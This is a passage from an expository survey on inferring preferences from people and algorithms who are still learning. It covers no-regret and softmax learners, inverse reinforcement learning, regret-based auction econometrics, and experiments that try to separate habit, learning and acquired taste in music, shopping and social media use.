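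Seeing the feedback removes this uncertainty. The observer needs to know only which album the listener heard, not how much they enjoyed it, because each album's payoff can be estimated from what listeners do next. With starting propensities of 5, an album worth x raises the chance of repeating its genre from 50 per cent to (5 + x)/(10 + x). If 64.3 per cent of listeners repeat the genre after a particular album, x is 4.

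Changing the feedback helps even more. If a service tosses a coin to decide whether each new subscriber's first album is jazz or folk, the two groups differ only in what they heard. With payoffs of 4 and 6, 64.3 per cent of those who heard jazz will choose jazz next, and 68.8 per cent of those who heard folk will choose folk. About 900 listeners in each group, each making one choice, would be enough to detect the difference.

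A bonus of known value can also supply the missing unit. Suppose a jazz album adds 0.8 times the starting propensity, and the same album with a 50 pence payment adds 1.0 times. If money strengthens a choice in the same way as enjoyment does, the 50 pence accounts for the extra 0.2, so the album's 0.8 is worth £2 to the listener.

### What any no-regret learner reveals

These calculations require the observer to know the exact learning rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from much weaker assumptions. The learner chooses repeatedly and sees the reward of each choice. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and has to guess the reward function in every round. The analysis covers simple repeated choices and tasks in which actions lead to new situations.

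They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may follow any rule, as long as its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, goes to zero. The other kind makes softmax choices based on estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards quickly enough for their average error to go to zero. This learner never stops making mistakes, because β stays fixed, but it eventually chooses like a softmax chooser who knows the true rewards.

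The observer's error can also be defined in three ways. The most lenient definition counts only how much a person would lose by taking the option that looks best under the inferred rewards. A stricter one compares the probabilities with which a softmax chooser would pick each option under the inferred and the true rewards. The strictest uses the largest error in any option's inferred reward. In the table, "yes" means some method drives the average error per round to zero, and "no" means no method can do so for every learner of that kind.

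| Learner | Finding the best option | Matching softmax probabilities | Recovering the size of every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Yes, by copying the last choice | No | No |
| Converging to softmax | Conjectured | Conjectured | Yes, by averaging |

To find the best option, the observer guesses in each round that the learner's previous choice is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. Anyone who acts on this guess repeats the learner's previous choice, and so loses exactly what the learner lost one round earlier. The first guess is arbitrary, but if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in that round is at most 1. The observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 plus the learner's total loss, and if the learner's average loss goes to zero, so does the observer's.

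One example proves that the observer cannot recover the size of the rewards. A listener who plays jazz in every round has no regret if jazz is worth 1 and folk 0, and also none if both are worth 1/2. The observer sees the same record in either case and must make the same guesses. The straight-line distance between the two reward functions is 0.71, so every guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them, however long the observer watches.

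The listener in this proof never tries folk. A no-regret learner can do this because the definition limits how much a person loses but does not require them to explore. The result therefore rules out a method that works for every no-regret learner, but not one designed for a particular learner.

### Averaging, and why it fails for Erev–Roth listeners

For a learner who converges to softmax choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend finding the rewards for which softmax choice probabilities equal the observed frequencies. With two genres, the estimated reward gap is ln(N₁/N₂)/β, the same as the static observer's estimate. Early mistakes don't distort the estimate in the long run because later choices eventually outnumber them.

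The guarantee can be loose. Suppose β = 1, the listener approaches an 80/20 split, and the total error in the listener's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of plays. The true rewards are then 0.69 above and below their average. After 10,000 plays, the bound guarantees with 95 per cent probability that each inferred reward is within about 0.57 of the truth, which is barely enough to rank the genres. The usual sampling error would be far smaller. The bound also loosens if some option is rarely chosen.

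Averaging also makes some progress towards the two conjectured results. If every inferred reward is within e of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectures would give bounds that do not get worse when an option is rare.

The basic Erev–Roth chooser is a no-regret learner, so copying the last choice works. If the better option pays u₁ and the worse one u₂, the total loss over T choices grows as T^(u₂/u₁). With payoffs of 2 and 1, this is the square root of T, so the average loss halves whenever the number of choices quadruples. This listener, with payoffs of 102 and 101, is still a no-regret learner, but the exponent is 0.99 and halving the average loss takes about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many choices. The slow progress matters little in practice, because the wrong genre reduces their enjoyment by only about 1 per cent.

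The averaging result does not apply to an Erev–Roth chooser. If one genre is better, the chance of playing the other falls towards zero, whereas a softmax chooser would keep playing it at a fixed rate. If both are equally good, the probabilities settle at a random split instead of 50/50. With experimentation, the chooser keeps playing both genres, but at a rate that depends on ε. The chooser is then not a no-regret learner, because a fixed share of plays goes to the worse genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore have no positive result about the size of this chooser's rewards. To infer that size, an observer has to use the likelihood and know the learning rule.

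### Watching someone improve

Other methods infer rewards from how a learner's behaviour changes. In 2019, Jacq, Geist and colleagues introduced the setting they called learning from a learner. They assumed that the learner improves by working out how good each action is under their current behaviour, then choosing by a softmax over those values. The new choice probabilities therefore reveal how the learner valued the actions under the old behaviour.

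Ramponi and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) studies learners who improve gradually. The observer sees a series of policies, with a set of behaviour records for each, and looks for the reward function that best explains every step from one policy to the next.

The listener with two genres shows how a step can reveal a payoff. Suppose the listener plays jazz with probability p and adjusts the log-odds of jazz in the direction that raises average enjoyment fastest. One step then changes the log-odds by

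α p(1 − p)(u_jazz − u_folk),

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and jazz is worth 2 points more than folk, a listener at 50/50 moves to log-odds of 0.05, or about 51.2 per cent jazz. An observer who sees this step and knows α can divide by 0.025 and recover the gap of 2. An observer who doesn't know α can recover the gap only up to a scale factor.

The main difficulty is detecting the step. The observer would need about 6,400 plays at the new probability to distinguish 51.2 from 50 per cent, and the listener would have to stop learning during those plays. This is possible with a computer program, which can be paused and run thousands of times, but not with a person.

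*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) infers a learner's reward from the actions it takes while learning, without access to its policies, but assumes that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) assumes that the observer sees noisy measurements of the direction in which the learner's reward increases, which choices between albums don't provide. His main example is an enemy radar that adapts to a drone.

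### When an explorer gives up

A single record can also be enough to estimate payoffs if the learner explores systematically. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study multi-armed bandits and estimate payoffs from when a learner gives up on an option.

One of their learners tries all the options in turn and keeps an average for each. It drops an option when its average falls too far behind the leader's, and the margin it allows shrinks as the averages become more reliable. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner plans to make T choices in total, the margin after r tries of each option is

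2√(2 ln T / r).

The observer can estimate the gap by calculating this margin at the last try before the learner dropped the option. With T = 10,000, an option that lasts 200 tries is about 0.61 worse than the best, and one that lasts 2,000 tries is about 0.19 worse. A similar calculation works for learners that always pick the option with the highest plausible payoff.

The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried the worse option. Guo and colleagues prove that no method could do much better, because even someone who saw the payoffs directly would face the same kind of sampling error. A learner who explores more therefore loses more payoff but gives the observer better estimates. In simulations with four options, the worst option's payoff was the hardest to estimate because the learner abandoned that option soonest.

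The observer can't infer payoff gaps from the total number of tries alone, because the relationship between the two varies between learners and options. It also isn't enough for the learner to have no regret. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best. The length of the trial period doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the observer can learn only which option came out best.

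An observer who knows the learner's general method but not how cautious the learner is can still recover the gaps up to a common factor. The observer could learn, for example, that one option is twice as far behind the best as another. Guo and colleagues also used the inference method to estimate the lifetimes of batteries under different charging procedures from the order in which an algorithm tested them. In such experiments, researchers may well know the algorithm because they chose it. People often choose at random, as an Erev–Roth listener does, but Guo and colleagues leave such learners for future work.

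### Inferring bidders' values from regret

Economists have applied a weaker assumption to a setting where they know much more about the payoffs. When someone searches the web, advertisers bid for places on the results page and pay if the person clicks. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) try to infer how much a click is worth to each advertiser. Earlier methods assumed that every advertiser had already found the best response to the others. The paper assumes only that each advertiser does almost as well on average as it would have done by always making the one bid that turned out best in hindsight.

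They compare the advertiser's record with what would have happened under some other fixed bid. Let ΔP be the change in clicks per auction, ΔC the change in cost, and ε the average regret the observer is willing to allow. The value v of a click must then satisfy

vΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every alternative bid. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 3 cents more. With no regret, a click can't be worth more than $1.50, or the advertiser should have bid higher. If a lower bid would have lost 0.02 clicks and saved 2 cents, a click must be worth at least $1. Allowing a regret of half a cent per auction widens the range to between $0.75 and $1.75.

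This is consistent with the proof that an observer can't infer the size of the rewards from a no-regret learner's choices. Here the observer also knows how many clicks each bid would have brought and what they would have cost, so the only unknown is the value of a click. The observer can infer that value from how the advertiser trades clicks against money, though the method may produce only a range. For the music listener, however, the observer doesn't know how rewarding either genre is.

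In data from Microsoft's search auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers often bid as much as 40 per cent less than a click was worth to them. Some of each advertiser's bids had almost no regret, but most had more, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. The researchers could not check their estimates because nobody outside the companies knew the true values.

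Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check estimates of players' values because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played advertisers in groups of five, and each group took part in 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes. Each player was randomly assigned a value per click of between 21 and 45 coins. Players changed their bids more and more often as the game went on.

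Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that gave the lowest regret over the second half of the game. Under payment rules that made it best to bid one's true value, the typical error was 23.4 per cent, the same as from simply averaging the bids. Under the rules that search engines commonly used, it was 25.5 per cent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two methods that assumed players had found their best responses. Only the difference between 25.5 and 30.6 per cent was statistically significant. Assuming low regret, which is weaker than assuming best responses, therefore did not reduce accuracy, though none of the methods was very accurate.

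The errors were also biased. Players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, but those with the lowest value lost more than 50 per cent. The values were assigned at random, so the players' personalities or education can't explain this difference. The low-value players should have accepted the worst positions on the page, but they kept bidding too much, perhaps because it is frustrating to keep losing. As a result, the method overestimated how much they valued clicks, by an average of 37 per cent for the lowest value under the search engines' rules.

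*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) improves on looking only for the minimum regret. It assumes that people are more likely to make sequences of choices with lower regret, much as a softmax chooser is more likely to pick better options. On Nisan and Noti's auctions and an older set of two-player games, its estimates were more accurate than those from the original regret method or from assuming equilibrium. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead assumes that bidders use a specific learning algorithm. Its method doesn't depend on the auction's rules, but it does depend on having the right algorithm.

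### Wants and the way people act on them

Every method so far assumes something about how the person learns. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can never justify such an assumption. What people do depends on both what they want and how they act on it, and an observer sees only what they do. For almost any set of wants, some way of acting on them would produce the same behaviour.

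The listener who plays jazz 75 per cent of the time could be a softmax chooser who prefers jazz by 1.10/β. They could also be an Erev–Roth learner who likes both genres equally. De Finetti's theorem implies that no test on the recorded choices can rule out this possibility. Or they could be perverse, preferring folk by 1.10/β and tending to pick whatever they like less. All three explanations predict the same plays, but a service that wants to please the listener should play jazz for the softmax chooser, folk for the perverse one, and either for the learner.

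Using the Erev–Roth likelihood for everyone would correct the static observer's mistake of finding preferences in people who have none, but it would miss preferences in people who have them. If the listener is a softmax chooser who prefers jazz, the log-odds of the next play will match the log-ratio of past plays, and an observer who uses this likelihood and assumes equal starting propensities will conclude that the genres are equally good.

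Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help us infer what a person wants, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the true one. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wanted only to do exactly what they did. This explanation includes no biases or mistakes. Human reasoning is full of both, so a faithful description of it would be much longer.

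Experiments can rule out some explanations. For example, assigning first albums by coin toss would distinguish the Erev–Roth learner from the softmax chooser. But no experiment can rule out the perverse explanation. Suppose a listener dislikes jazz by 4 points and folk by 6, and each album strengthens their tendency to choose its genre by as much as they disliked it. They will always choose exactly like someone who enjoys jazz by 4 points and folk by 6 and follows the ordinary rule.

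In practice, researchers can draw on knowledge from outside the record of choices. Hardly anyone believes that people systematically seek out what they hate, and asking listeners what they enjoyed would help to rule this out, assuming they answer honestly. Researchers can also study how people learn when the payoffs are known, as Nisan and Noti did with coins, and apply the findings where the payoffs are unknown. They then have to assume that people wanted the coins and that they learn about music in a similar way. Such assumptions may be true, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that the observer has to defend them on grounds other than the choices.

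### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice face the same problem in another form. A person's choices depend on their rewards and on their beliefs about what will happen after each action, which may be wrong. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone can't determine both the rewards and the beliefs. Suppose a music service has ten pages and the listener can take two actions on each. The observer has only ten choice probabilities, one per page, from which to infer 20 rewards, 180 beliefs about which page comes next, and how much the listener discounts the future.

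The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from what happened. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that never estimate these probabilities still depend on the assumption. But the assumption fails for people who are learning, because they can't know the true probabilities yet.

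Even if the beliefs are right, the observer needs to know some of the rewards. The observer can fix the reward of one action in every situation. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serialised fiction and set the value of quitting a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards can be wrong even when the model fits the choices perfectly. The observer can instead watch the same person in two environments that respond differently enough to actions, which determines the rewards up to a constant. But if the person is still learning about the second environment, their beliefs about it may be wrong too.

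Sometimes the observer already knows the rewards and can infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server only wants to win the game. They could then estimate each server's beliefs about the chance of winning after serving in different directions, and they attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Without that assumption, the same serves could have reflected a preference for certain shots. Rawat and Rust note that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little work on people whose reasoning is limited, or on distinguishing an inability to find the best choice from mistaken beliefs.

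An observer can recover both beliefs and rewards under stronger conditions. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites a 2021 result that recovers both for people whose beliefs may be wrong, provided that choice probabilities vary enough and the observer can justify exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some factor affects only part of the model. For example, a critic's review might change what a listener expects from folk without changing how much they enjoy hearing it. A change in their choices after reading the review would then reflect their beliefs and not their taste. But if the review also taught them what to listen for, it would change their taste too.

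## Telling learning, habit and changed taste apart in human data

A listener who plays jazz 80 per cent of the time, month after month, may have learned that they like it, formed a habit that doesn't depend on payoffs, changed their taste, or had a stable taste they always knew about. All four explanations predict that the listener will keep playing jazz next month, but their predictions differ once the listener's circumstances change.

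| Cause of the 80 per cent | Jazz albums stop being enjoyable | Jazz disappears for three months, then returns | The listener finds out exactly how much they would enjoy folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, known taste | Switches on noticing | Back to 80 per cent at once | No change |
| Learned payoffs | Switches gradually | Back to jazz, unless folk proved better than expected | Switches if folk is better |
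| Habit without valuation | Carries on | Less jazz, because a folk habit has formed | No change |
| Taste that grew with use | Switches on noticing | Less jazz at first, and less enjoyment of it | No change |

How quickly a learner switches depends on the learning rule. Suppose an Erev–Roth listener has a propensity of 40 for jazz and 10 for folk. Jazz albums then become worthless, while folk albums are still worth 6 points each. A payoff of zero subtracts nothing, so jazz stays at 40 and folk needs five plays to catch up, which takes about 16 rounds on average. If both genres became worthless, this listener would go on playing jazz 80 per cent of the time forever, just like someone with a habit. A listener who kept a running average of each genre's payoffs would instead drift towards an even split.

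### Differences between people that look like habit

Economists faced a version of this problem when they studied employment. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out two possible explanations. The first, true state dependence, is that working changes a person's preferences, wages or opportunities, so that an otherwise identical person who had not worked would now behave differently. The second is that people differ in lasting ways that the data do not record, and past work is only a sign of who was already more likely to work.

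Lasting differences between listeners can make past choices appear to have a large effect on later ones. Suppose nobody learns or forms habits, but half of all listeners play jazz with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. An analyst who pools their records will find that people play jazz 68 per cent of the time after a jazz album and 32 per cent of the time after a folk album. The previous album has no effect on the next choice, but a jazz album appears to more than double the chance of another.

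The usual remedy is to follow the same people for a long time, give each person their own baseline, and let the last choice enter today's utility. For person i and option j, this gives

U_ij(t) = R_ij + κ × [1 if i chose j last time, otherwise 0] + noise,

where κ measures state dependence. With the noise that produces softmax choice, the log-odds of jazz are β(R_jazz − R_folk + κ) after a jazz album and β(R_jazz − R_folk − κ) after a folk album. (Heckman's own model counts all earlier periods of work, and not only the latest.)

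A static observer who leaves out κ will exaggerate preferences. Suppose β = 1, κ = 1 and the true gap in favour of jazz is 0.5. The listener then plays jazz 82 per cent of the time after jazz and 38 per cent of the time after folk, or 67 per cent overall. From that overall figure the observer infers a gap of 0.73, which is almost 50 per cent too large.

Unlike the counts, the order of the plays can reveal κ. Someone who chooses independently each time and plays jazz 80 per cent of the time will switch genre between 32 per cent of consecutive plays. A listener with the same share of jazz who switches only half as often is being influenced by something that lasts from one play to the next, but it may not be the last choice. Heckman describes four imaginary urns, including one in which somebody replaces a few balls at random after every draw, whatever the draw was. Recent draws then help to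 predict the next one without influencing it. The equivalent for the listener would be a mood, or a month of late nights at work, that happens to favour jazz.

In another of Heckman's urns, drawing a red ball adds more red balls, but drawing a black ball adds nothing. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one red ball after each red draw, the chance of red and then black is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, while the chance of black and then red is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Under fixed differences between people, the two orders would be equally likely. Records of the same people over time can therefore distinguish reinforcement from fixed differences when only one of the options reinforces itself, as work may do and staying at home may not. If a listener's jazz and folk albums reinforce themselves equally, as the colours do in the Pólya urn, de Finetti's theorem still applies and the records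 cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Heckman tested these ideas on three years of data on married American women. For women aged 45 to 59, the estimated effect of recent work experience was 1.46 in a model that ignored unrecorded differences between women, and 0.136 in one that allowed for them. The first model also predicted far more movement in and out of work than there was, because most women worked either every year or not at all. Some effect of past work seemed to remain in this age group, but the evidence was weak unless Heckman assumed that the unrecorded influences behaved the same way every year. Recent experience had no detectable effect on women aged 30 to 44.

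Even when κ is measured well, the method only separates stable taste from everything else, without distinguishing habit, learning and changed taste from one another. Heckman lists several possible causes of state dependence in employment, including skills acquired at work, the cost of finding a first job, and a psychological process in which working reinforces the wish to work.

### Loyal shoppers

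Supermarket purchases offer a better test, because prices change from week to week for reasons unrelated to any one shopper. Suppose a household usually buys one brand of orange juice, but one week buys another because it is on sale. If the household is then more likely to buy the new brand the following week, when the price is back to normal, the purchase itself has had an effect, because last week's price would not change a lasting preference or a passing mood.

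Many researchers have found that shoppers tend to buy again what they bought before. This effect usually shrinks but doesn't disappear when models account better for differences between households. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, showed that it remains even when a model lets tastes vary very flexibly across households, and that week-to-week drift in tastes doesn't explain it either.

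Dubé and colleagues then compared three possible causes. Buying or consuming a brand may change a household's preferences, creating a form of loyalty. Looking for alternatives may take effort, so the household sticks with what it knows. Or the household may still be learning how good each brand is. Learning should matter less as the household gains experience, because it has less left to discover about each brand. The effort of searching should matter less when a shop displays a rival brand at the end of the aisle. The researchers concluded that their data fitted loyalty but not search or learning.

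That result is a reason not to assume that every self-reinforcing choice comes from learning, at least for cheap goods that people have bought for years. It applies less to new subscribers to a music service, who have much more to find out. "Loyalty" also doesn't distinguish a household that has come to like the juice more from one that buys it out of habit.

The size of the effect is also less certain than its existence. When a shopping record begins, the household is already loyal to a brand, and which brand depends partly on its tastes. An analyst who assumes this initial loyalty is unrelated to taste will confuse the two. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that mishandling the initial loyalty can throw off the estimate of state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

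### Fixed tastes with a memory, or new tastes

Economists have two ways to describe a listener who really does enjoy jazz more after thirty hours of it. In one, associated with George Stigler and Gary Becker, the listener's underlying tastes never change, and past listening is one of the things that determine how much they enjoy the next hour. An experienced listener and a beginner could have the same reward function and differ only in how much jazz they have heard.

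Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use a model of this kind. Let x be the hours a person spends on something in one period, and s the stock left over from earlier periods. The stock evolves according to

s(t + 1) = ρ[s(t) + x(t)],

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that survives into the next period. With slightly different letters from theirs, the value of the current period is

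(a − p)x − (b/2)x² + ksx + ws.

Here a is the basic appeal of the activity, p is its price per hour, and b sets how quickly extra hours become less enjoyable. If k is positive, past use makes each further hour more attractive, which economists call habit formation. The number w is the direct effect of the stock on the person's life, which can be negative, as with a smoker's damaged lungs.

Becker and Murphy's 1988 "rational" model of addiction is the special case in which people foresee how what they consume now will change what they want later, and plan for it. In this model, someone who knows that cigarettes will cost more next year smokes less this year so that they will want fewer by then. Allcott and colleagues add two departures from rationality. People may choose as if their habit stock were not going to change, and they may give in to temptation, choosing as if each hour were worth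 an extra amount g that they would not have counted in advance.

A person who ignores the future altogether will choose

x = (a + g − p + ks) / b.

This formula makes it hard to infer what the person values from their hours of use. The appeal a and the temptation g appear only as a sum, so an observer cannot tell from the hours how much of the use the person would endorse on reflection. The formula also omits w, so two otherwise identical people would spend the same number of hours on the habit even if it enriched one and harmed the other.

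Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, takes the other view, that markets and other economic institutions help form people's tastes as well as allocate goods. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* formalizes this idea in a model where exposure to market risk shapes people's attitudes to risk. Here too there is a rival explanation, because the hot stove effect makes people who have had bad luck behave cautiously even if their attitude to risk never changes.

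The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same behavior. If a listener's taste appears to change in June, a fixed reward function that includes the first five months of listening among its inputs can predict the same plays as a reward function that changes in June. But the two descriptions suggest different answers about what would be good for the listener. With one fixed function, an observer who knows w can in principle compare a life with a large stock of past jazz listening to a life without it. If the listener's tastes in January and June are simply different, the data provide no common scale for comparing them, and it may matter a great deal who or what caused the change.

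### How much phone use is habit?

Allcott and colleagues estimated their model with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants about $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time during one three-week period. Independently, 60 per cent got a tool for setting daily limits on their use of each app.

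While it lasted, the payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. People who had received the offer still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the phone less had made them want to use it less. Lasting differences between people cannot explain the result, because the offer was assigned at random.

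Two details count against the explanation that participants learned they had been missing little. First, the effect faded, whereas the effect of learning should last. Second, before the payments began, participants predicted quite accurately how much they would use the apps after the payments ended. People usually can't predict which way learning something will change their minds, because if they could, they would have changed them already.

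Participants barely acted on this foresight. If they had taken their future habits fully into account, those who knew that payments would start in three weeks would have begun to cut down at once. The actual response was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who look ahead, and it may have been zero. The simple formula above is therefore a fair approximation of their behaviour, and their screen time reveals very little about whether the accumulated habit makes their lives better or worse.

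The limits addressed temptation. Although nobody was paid to use them, 78 per cent of those who had the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them in force to the end. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. A softmax chooser with a fixed taste for Instagram would have no reason to limit its own access to the app.

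Habit makes a lapse of self-control more harmful, because an extra hour today makes another hour more tempting tomorrow. In a rough calculation that assumes people ignore the future, declines of 56, 19 and 12 minutes imply that about 29 per cent of the stock of habit survives each three-week period, and that each hour cut in one period leads to about 20 minutes less use in the next. If a change is permanent, the total effect grows to about 1.9 times the initial one, so removing 22 minutes' worth of temptation would eventually cut use by about 42 minutes a day. The full model of Allcott and colleagues gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of the time participants spent on these apps.

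That figure depends on assumptions, such as a linear response to price, and on people who volunteered through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement during a pandemic. The 56, 19 and 12 minutes do not depend on the model, though they come from the same volunteers. The question now also matters in law. A decision in the United States found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, three months before Brookings (2026) published a brief on the experiment.

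### Posting for likes

Allcott and colleagues varied the price of using an app, but not the benefit people got from it. Likes are closer to the payoffs in the Erev–Roth models, because they arrive after each post and anyone can count them. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening.

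Their model does not ask what people post, only how long they wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means going without the likes that another post would have brought. In the simplest version of this trade-off, a wait of τ costs C/τ in effort and rτ in missed likes, where r is the average rate at which likes have been coming in. The total is smallest at

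τ = √(C/r),

so people should post more often when they have been receiving more likes, and a 1 per cent rise in r should shorten the wait by about 0.5 per cent.

On Instagram, when the model's estimate of that rate was 1 per cent higher, people waited 0.34 per cent less time between posts, or about five minutes less. They waited about 18 per cent less time, or eight hours less, when the rate was high than when it was low. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model fitted better than one in which people post at a constant average rate.

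Outperforming a constant rate is weak evidence, however, because likes could predict posting without causing it. A holiday, for example, could bring both better photographs and more frequent posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce. So likes do affect how fast people post, at least over 25 minutes, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also account for the eight hours on Instagram.

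### Habits without values

In the meme experiment, the feedback accounted for the difference. But *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that Edward Thorndike proposed both a law of effect and a law of exercise, and that under the law of exercise people tend to repeat what they have done before regardless of reward. In a chapter on habits and goals, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that the common practice of modelling habit as a kind of reward learning conflicts with this older idea.

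One can write a habit of this kind as a strength h between 0 and 1 for each genre. After each play,

h_k ← h_k + α(1 − h_k) for the genre k that the listener played, and
h_j ← (1 − α)h_j for every other genre j.

With α = 0.1 and a strength of 0.8 for jazz, one more jazz album raises the strength to 0.82, whether the listener loved it or hated it. If listeners chose by habit alone, with probabilities equal to the strengths, the average strength for jazz would stay the same. But each listener would eventually settle permanently on one genre by chance, and 80 per cent of those who started at 0.8 would end up playing only jazz. An observer would infer a very strong preference from these choices, even though preference played no part in them.

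The laboratory evidence for such habits is mixed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, but these had little relation to the usual measure of habit, which is whether people keep working for a reward that has lost its value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to strengthen this second kind of habit through longer training. People kept responding for worthless outcomes to some extent, but no more after long training than after short training.

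How far a habit resists a change in reward also seems to depend on the size of the change. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts people towards a previously rewarded action. The cue still had its full effect when the outcome became slightly less attractive, for example because people had eaten their fill, but a much weaker one when the outcome became worthless. Similarly, someone who plays jazz albums out of habit would probably keep doing so for a long time if the albums became slightly duller, but not if they became unlistenable.

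### Learning and habit in the same person

Collins explained laboratory learning with working memory and habit instead of a running tally of payoffs. Outside the laboratory, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, looked for both habit and reward learning in 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. They compared seven models of the time between posts. In some, the posting rate was constant or followed a smooth trend. In others, it depended on recent likes or on the user's own recent posting rate, and two combined likes with past behaviour. The combined models fitted best, and both beat the model of Lindström and colleagues.

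Good fit alone does not show that likes matter, so Turner and colleagues also tested whether people post again sooner after a post gets more likes than usual, as they should if they learn from likes. In simulations of the seven models, this pattern appeared only when the model included learning from rewards. It also appeared in the real data, where it was stronger than in simulations of the combined models, so those models seem to underestimate learning.

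Frequent posters showed more habit, but posting frequency explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in habit between users. Younger people and women relied slightly more on reward learning than older people and men did. Neither habit nor reward learning was related to how happy people said they were.

In this model, "habit" means that a user's recent rate of posting predicts the gap before their next post, over and above the likes. A demanding job or an election campaign would produce the same pattern, because either can keep someone's posting rate high or low for weeks. Heckman illustrates this case with an urn whose balls are randomly replaced. Turner and colleagues included a smooth trend as a rival explanation, but it would not capture influences that come and go, so some of what they measure as habit may be due to circumstances. They acknowledge that the model simplifies a complicated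 process and treats all posts as the same action.

### Designs that separate the causes

An intervention can often remove this kind of doubt because it makes what people get independent of what they are like. More detailed models of the same records cannot remove it.

Randomising the feedback isolates the effect of payoffs. It can show that likes speed up posting, but it cannot detect a habit that doesn't depend on likes. Detecting such a habit requires randomising the choices as well. Suppose that, for each listener, one coin toss picks the only genre a service offers that day, and another decides whether the album is good (6 points) or a dud (0 points). Each genre starts with a strength of 10, and a habit without valuation adds 5 for every play. The chance of folk the next day would then be as follows.

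| Listener | After a good folk album | After a dud folk album | After a good jazz album | After a dud jazz album |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable taste, likes both equally | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erev–Roth learner | 62% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Habit without valuation | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Comparing good albums with duds shows the effect of the payoff, and comparing dud folk with dud jazz shows the effect of repetition. A dud folk album would put off someone who keeps an average for each genre, so their chance of choosing folk would fall below 50 per cent. The service would need about 290 listeners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the Erev–Roth learner's difference between 62 and 50 per cent.

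The listener has to press play in this design. If the service substituted a folk album for the jazz album they had asked for, they would hear the folk without having chosen it, and a habit of choosing it might not form. Substitution can therefore help separate the effect of consuming something from the habit of choosing it. *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* proposes using cases where people consume something other than what they chose, as when a car hire firm gives a customer a free upgrade. The customer's choice reveals their taste, but the car they drive is partly a matter of chance, so if the upgrade changes what they book next time, the change came from driving the car.

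Taking an option away for longer tests how durable the effect is. When the option returns, a habit or an acquired taste should recover over time, but someone who found a better alternative in the meantime should not go back. Allcott and colleagues used a milder form of removal, paying people to stay away, and their main evidence of habit was the slow recovery afterwards. Removal works badly when people switch to a close substitute, since listening to soul, for example, may maintain a taste for jazz.

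None of these designs easily separates habit from acquired taste, because both make people choose more of what they have already had. It helps to ask people how much they like the same thing at different times. If a listener rates a jazz album in January and in June, a growing taste should raise the rating, whereas a habit should raise only the number of plays. Learning should change what the listener expects from albums they haven't heard, but not their opinion of one they know well.

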